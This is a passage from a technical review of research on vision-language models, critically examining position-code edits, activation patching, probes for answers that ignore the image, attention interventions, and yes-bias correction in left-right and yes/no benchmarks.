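These questions have only two options, however, so any damage that makes a model change its answer looks like a reversal. The researchers also shifted the column numbers by half the picture's width, which changed 77.6% to 84.0% of the answers. This shift swaps the left and right halves of the picture, so it reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the midline. But in one model, InternVL3-2B, the shift changed more answers when it kept the objects' order (96.8%) than when it reversed that order (82.6%). Much of the shift's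 effect must therefore come from damage.

Randomly shuffling the columns allows a fairer comparison. The share of answers that changed was 19 to 31 percentage points higher when a shuffle happened to reverse the two objects than when it kept them in order. What'sUp, the test with staged photographs, also helps because its answer options include "on" and "under" as well as "left" and "right". On this test, mirroring the code turned 72% to 95% of the correct left–right answers into their opposites.

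Removing the horizontal part of the code simulates an encoding failure. It lowered left–right accuracy to 48–50% in the three models tested, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" 99.2% of the time.

The same model has a milder form of this default when its code is intact. It answers "left" to 71.0% of the questions, although "left" is correct for only 47.8%, and its accuracy is 73.1%. These figures imply that it says "left" about 96% of the time when "left" is correct and 48% of the time when "right" is correct, which gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.8. Under signal detection theory, a model with this sensitivity and a neutral threshold would be about 82% accurate, so the bias accounts for roughly nine percentage points of the model's error and weak evidence for the other 18.

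Evidence that is weak at the answer stage may still have been encoded strongly. In most of their errors, these models give the same answer when the objects swap roles. This suggests a binding failure, but the models would also repeat their answer if they failed to locate the objects or ignored the second one. The position-code edits can't show which explanation is right, because the main measurements come from questions the models had answered correctly.

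### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching is a more general way to intervene. A researcher runs the model on two inputs with opposite answers, such as a cup to the left of a plate and the same cup to the right of the plate, then repeats the second run with some of its activations replaced by those from the first. If the model now gives the first run's answer, the copied activations carried information that affects the answer.

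Song and colleagues used this method on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When the two objects in the picture were swapped, the activations of the image patches restored the original answer in the early and middle layers, those of the object names in the question did so in the middle layers, and those of the last token before the answer did so in the late layers. Location information therefore seems to move from the picture to the object names and then to the answer.

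The researchers tested the middle step directly. They averaged the activations at the names of objects on the left and, separately, at the names of objects on the right, then took the difference. Adding or subtracting this difference at the names in a new question should make the model answer as if the objects had traded places. In the most responsive layer, it did so for 75% to 94% of the image questions, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size had much less effect.

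Song and colleagues found a similar difference for an object's role in the question. In "Is the cup left or right of the plate?", the model has to locate the cup, and the plate is the reference point. They used simple drawings of coloured shapes to measure how the activations for an object's name change between these two roles. They then strengthened this role signal while the models answered questions about What'sUp photographs.

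| Model | Single questions right | Role-swapped pairs right | Pairs with the objects' places swapped right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% → 84.0% | 70.6% → 73.9% | 66.3% → 67.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 97.3% → 97.4% | 96.1% → 96.6% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Pixtral | 83.5% → 85.0% | 69.1% → 72.3% | 67.3% → 70.5% |

The gains show that weak binding causes some of the failed pairs, since the researchers had changed neither the picture nor the models' training. But the gains are small. LLaVA-1.6 originally failed 29.4% of the role-swapped pairs, and strengthening the role signal lowered that by a net 3.3 percentage points, or about one failure in nine. The remaining failures could have other causes, or a signal learned from drawings may be too crude to fix them.

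Patching the image activations had no effect when only the roles in the question changed. These models process their input in order, and the image comes before the question, so the image activations are the same whichever question follows. This suggests a test of binding that needs no access to the model's internals. The tester puts one copy of the question before the image and another after it, so that the model can use the question when it processes the image. If more pairs pass than when both copies come after the image, the order of the input was part of the problem.

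### What a successful patch can mean

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* applied patching to a default answer. LLaVA-1.5 often accepted plainly false statements about a picture, and it almost never changed its verdict when the MATS test inverted a statement. The researcher took activations from runs in which the model had correctly rejected a false statement and copied them into runs in which it had accepted one. This changed the model's answer from TRUE to FALSE in about 23% of 420 attempts.

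Copying the output of attention, which combines information from different image patches and words, worked better than copying other parts. The paper concludes that the model fails where it combines text and vision, in its "mid-to-late" layers. But it also names layers 7 and 8 as the most effective, which are early in LLaVA-1.5's 32-layer language model, so the location is uncertain.

The 23% is also hard to interpret as a repair rate. The activations came from a run that had already reached the answer FALSE, which was also the correct answer for the other run. The patch could therefore have copied that answer without improving the comparison between statement and picture. The paper reports that its effects survived controls with randomly chosen runs. A stricter control would use activations from runs that answered FALSE about an unrelated picture. If those worked equally well, the patch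 would only be supplying the answer FALSE.

Song and colleagues' patches to the last token have the same weakness, because by then the activations may contain little except the answer. Their patches to the image are more informative, because the model processes the image before the question and can't have computed an answer yet.

### Probing for answers that ignore the image

Other researchers have looked for signs inside the model that it is ignoring an image it was given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) started from the finding that models often answer questions about missing images as if they could see them. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model had said it couldn't answer when the image was missing.

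A probe could learn to tell these apart by topic, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They kept questions for which some wordings led to a mirage-like reply and others didn't, giving them both kinds of reply for the same image and nearly the same question. The table shows how often a simple probe identified the right label from the activations of two models, compared with a classifier that saw only the text of the replies and with the 50% expected from guessing.

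| Model and benchmark | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, college subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical exams (MedXpertQA) | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, college subjects | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, medical exams | 57.2% | 45.5% |

Outside radiology, the probes were not much better than the text classifier, and for Qwen they were not much better than guessing. Another version used the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, and scored up to 97.4%. That result may be partly circular, because the researchers defined the labels by what the model did without the image. If the activations include a reply such as "I can't see an image", the probe only has to detect the refusal.

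The labels are also uncertain, because a model counts as mirage-like if it always answers "yes", or if it reads an X-ray correctly but would have guessed the same answer without it.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirage-like replies arise either because the model answers from the text alone or because the question leads it to represent an image that isn't there. They base this on the radiology benchmark, where the probes worked best. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the radiology questions with mirage-like replies as needing the image, compared with 58% and 50% on the other two benchmarks. If this division matched the two sources, training separate probes on questions that did and didn't need the image should have improved the probes, but it didn't. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis, and testing it would require patching or a similar intervention.

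### How the form of the question changes attention

The yes/no format may itself make a model use the image less. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions in open, yes/no and multiple-choice form. When models from three families answered the open question correctly, they still missed at least one of the other forms more than 15% of the time. Some of these failures are expected, because a few of the correct open answers must have been lucky and each model then had two chances to fail. The failures were most common on questions about counting and spatial relations.

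The researchers then estimated how much of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention went to each part of the image. The region containing the answer received 19% with open questions, about 12% with yes/no questions and about 13% with multiple choice. Changing the question itself had about three times as much effect as changing an added instruction such as "Answer with Yes or No".

To test whether this mattered, they forced attention back toward its level for open questions. The table shows the gain in percentage points on V\*, a set of about 300 questions on small details, and on the more general GQA.

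| Change to attention | V\*, yes/no | V\*, multiple choice | GQA, both forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More to the whole image | +2.7 | +1.6 | About +0.2 |
| More to the relevant region | +2.0 | +2.9 | About +1.3 |

Fan and colleagues call misplaced attention the main cause of the errors, but gains this small leave most of the inconsistency unexplained. On V\*, 2.7 points is about eight questions. The second method also relied on human annotations of where to look, which a model wouldn't have in ordinary use.

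One correction needs no annotations. It adds eight trained tokens to the end of a yes/no or multiple-choice prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The training rewards correct answers and attention that resembles the pattern for open-ended questions. With these tokens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 67.0% to 69.5% on V\* and from 87.7% to 88.7% on POPE, the test about absent objects, but fell from 71.5% to 68.8% on a visual subset of HallusionBench. Averaged over four benchmarks, it gained 1.6 points with both rewards and only 0.2 without the attention reward.

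### Taking attention from the system prompt

Chan and colleagues connect the yes-bias of LLaVA-1.5-7B to the system prompt, the start marker and general instruction that the model receives before the image. Earlier work had found that this text often receives more than 70% of a VLM's attention, although it contains no information about the image or the question. The researchers set this attention to zero in the last eight of the model's 32 layers and redistributed it to the image and the question, in proportion to the attention each already had.

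The table shows the effect on six benchmarks. One of them, BEAF, uses photographs with objects edited out. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies and yes-rates.

| Benchmark | "Yes" is correct | "Yes" replies | Accuracy | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 34% | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| HallusionBench | 42% | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.2 → 0.3 |
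| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.0 → 0.9 |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| MME | 50% | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.7 → 1.6 |

Accuracy rose on five benchmarks, but sensitivity, the ability to tell true statements from false ones, hardly changed on most of them and fell on Winoground. The model mainly became less likely to answer "yes". This also explains the loss on MME, where the model already answered "yes" too rarely and the change moved it further from the correct rate.

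Chan and colleagues explain the MME scores differently. They propose that attention to the system prompt encourages the model to rely on a coarse summary of its input, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to tell two similar captions apart. In support, they found that image and text activations became less alike after the change. Their explanation may be right, but a shift in the model's threshold is enough to account for the scores.

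Pair accuracy leads to a similar conclusion. On Winoground, it rose from 7.4% to 19.5%, a large gain but still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

Moving all of the system prompt's attention to the question, and none to the image, raised accuracy on HallusionBench even more, to 58.0%. But always answering "no" would score 57.8% there, so the higher accuracy alone establishes little. The model did not always answer "no". It said "yes" 39% of the time and got 23.3% of its pairs fully right.

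### Subtracting a measured bias

If a correction mostly moves the threshold, a tester can do the same thing more directly by measuring the bias and subtracting it. This requires the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Let

*L* = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no").

The tester averages *L* over a separate set of reversed pairs, in which "yes" and "no" are correct equally often, and calls the average *b*. For each new question, the tester subtracts *b* from *L* and takes the answer as "yes" if the result is above zero.

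Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when "yes" is correct and 80% when it isn't, while another gives it 90% every time. Both answer "yes" to everything, so both have a pair accuracy of 0%.

| | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | After subtracting *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with some information | 95% | 80% | 69% and 31% |
| Model with none | 90% | 90% | 50% and 50% |

The first model now passes every pair. The second no longer has a default answer but still can't tell the two questions in a pair apart. Subtracting the bias can reveal what a model knows, but it can't create a difference between the two questions, because the same number is subtracted from both scores.

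Correcting a default answer can raise accuracy a lot or hardly at all. Moving GPT-4o's cut-off between answers produced many more correct ones on NaturalBench. But training Qwen2-VL-7B to stop always answering "forward" barely raised its accuracy, so the default had been masking little ability to answer correctly.

The average being subtracted has to come from a separate set of pairs. If the tester instead subtracts each pair's own average, the two corrected values always have opposite signs, so even a model with no useful information would pass half the pairs.

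The bias also has to be measured on questions in the same form as the ones being corrected, because the models in O3-D, the depth test, showed a different bias when the format changed. LLaVA-1.5's scores on MME show what happens when a correction that suits one benchmark is applied to another.

### Training on reversed questions

Training can add knowledge as well as remove a bias. Reversing a question is an easy way to create another training example, because the answer to the original question gives the answer to the reversed one. SAGE, the training system built on valid reversals, creates examples this way. Xue and colleagues apply the idea to video with ArrowRL, which rewards a model for answering differently when a clip runs backward.

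Like the flip rate, a reward for changing the answer doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. The reward must therefore also depend on correctness, and it should exclude cases where the answer should stay the same, such as a clip of a swinging pendulum.

A model trained on correct answers may still learn something narrower than the trainer intended. If the training pictures always have one object in each half, it could learn to report only which half the first-named object is in. A role swap with both objects in the same half would reveal this, but more pairs with one object in each half wouldn't.

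BedBench shows how narrow the gains can be. After training Qwen3.5-27B to count the cubes of each colour, the researchers asked it which colours were the most common in each object. It answered correctly only 35.0% of the time from the pictures, and 74.2% when given its own counts as text. Among objects whose counts it had got exactly right, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. The model had learned to produce the counts when asked for them, but it didn't use them to work out which colours were the most common.

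Testers should therefore keep some kinds of reversal out of training. If a model trained on relation inversions also improves on role swaps, mirrored photographs and questions with neutral labels, it has probably learned something about the relation. Song and colleagues' role signal passed a modest version of this test. They derived it from drawings and from questions with the roles exchanged, and in two of the three models it also raised the score on photographs in which the objects themselves had changed places.
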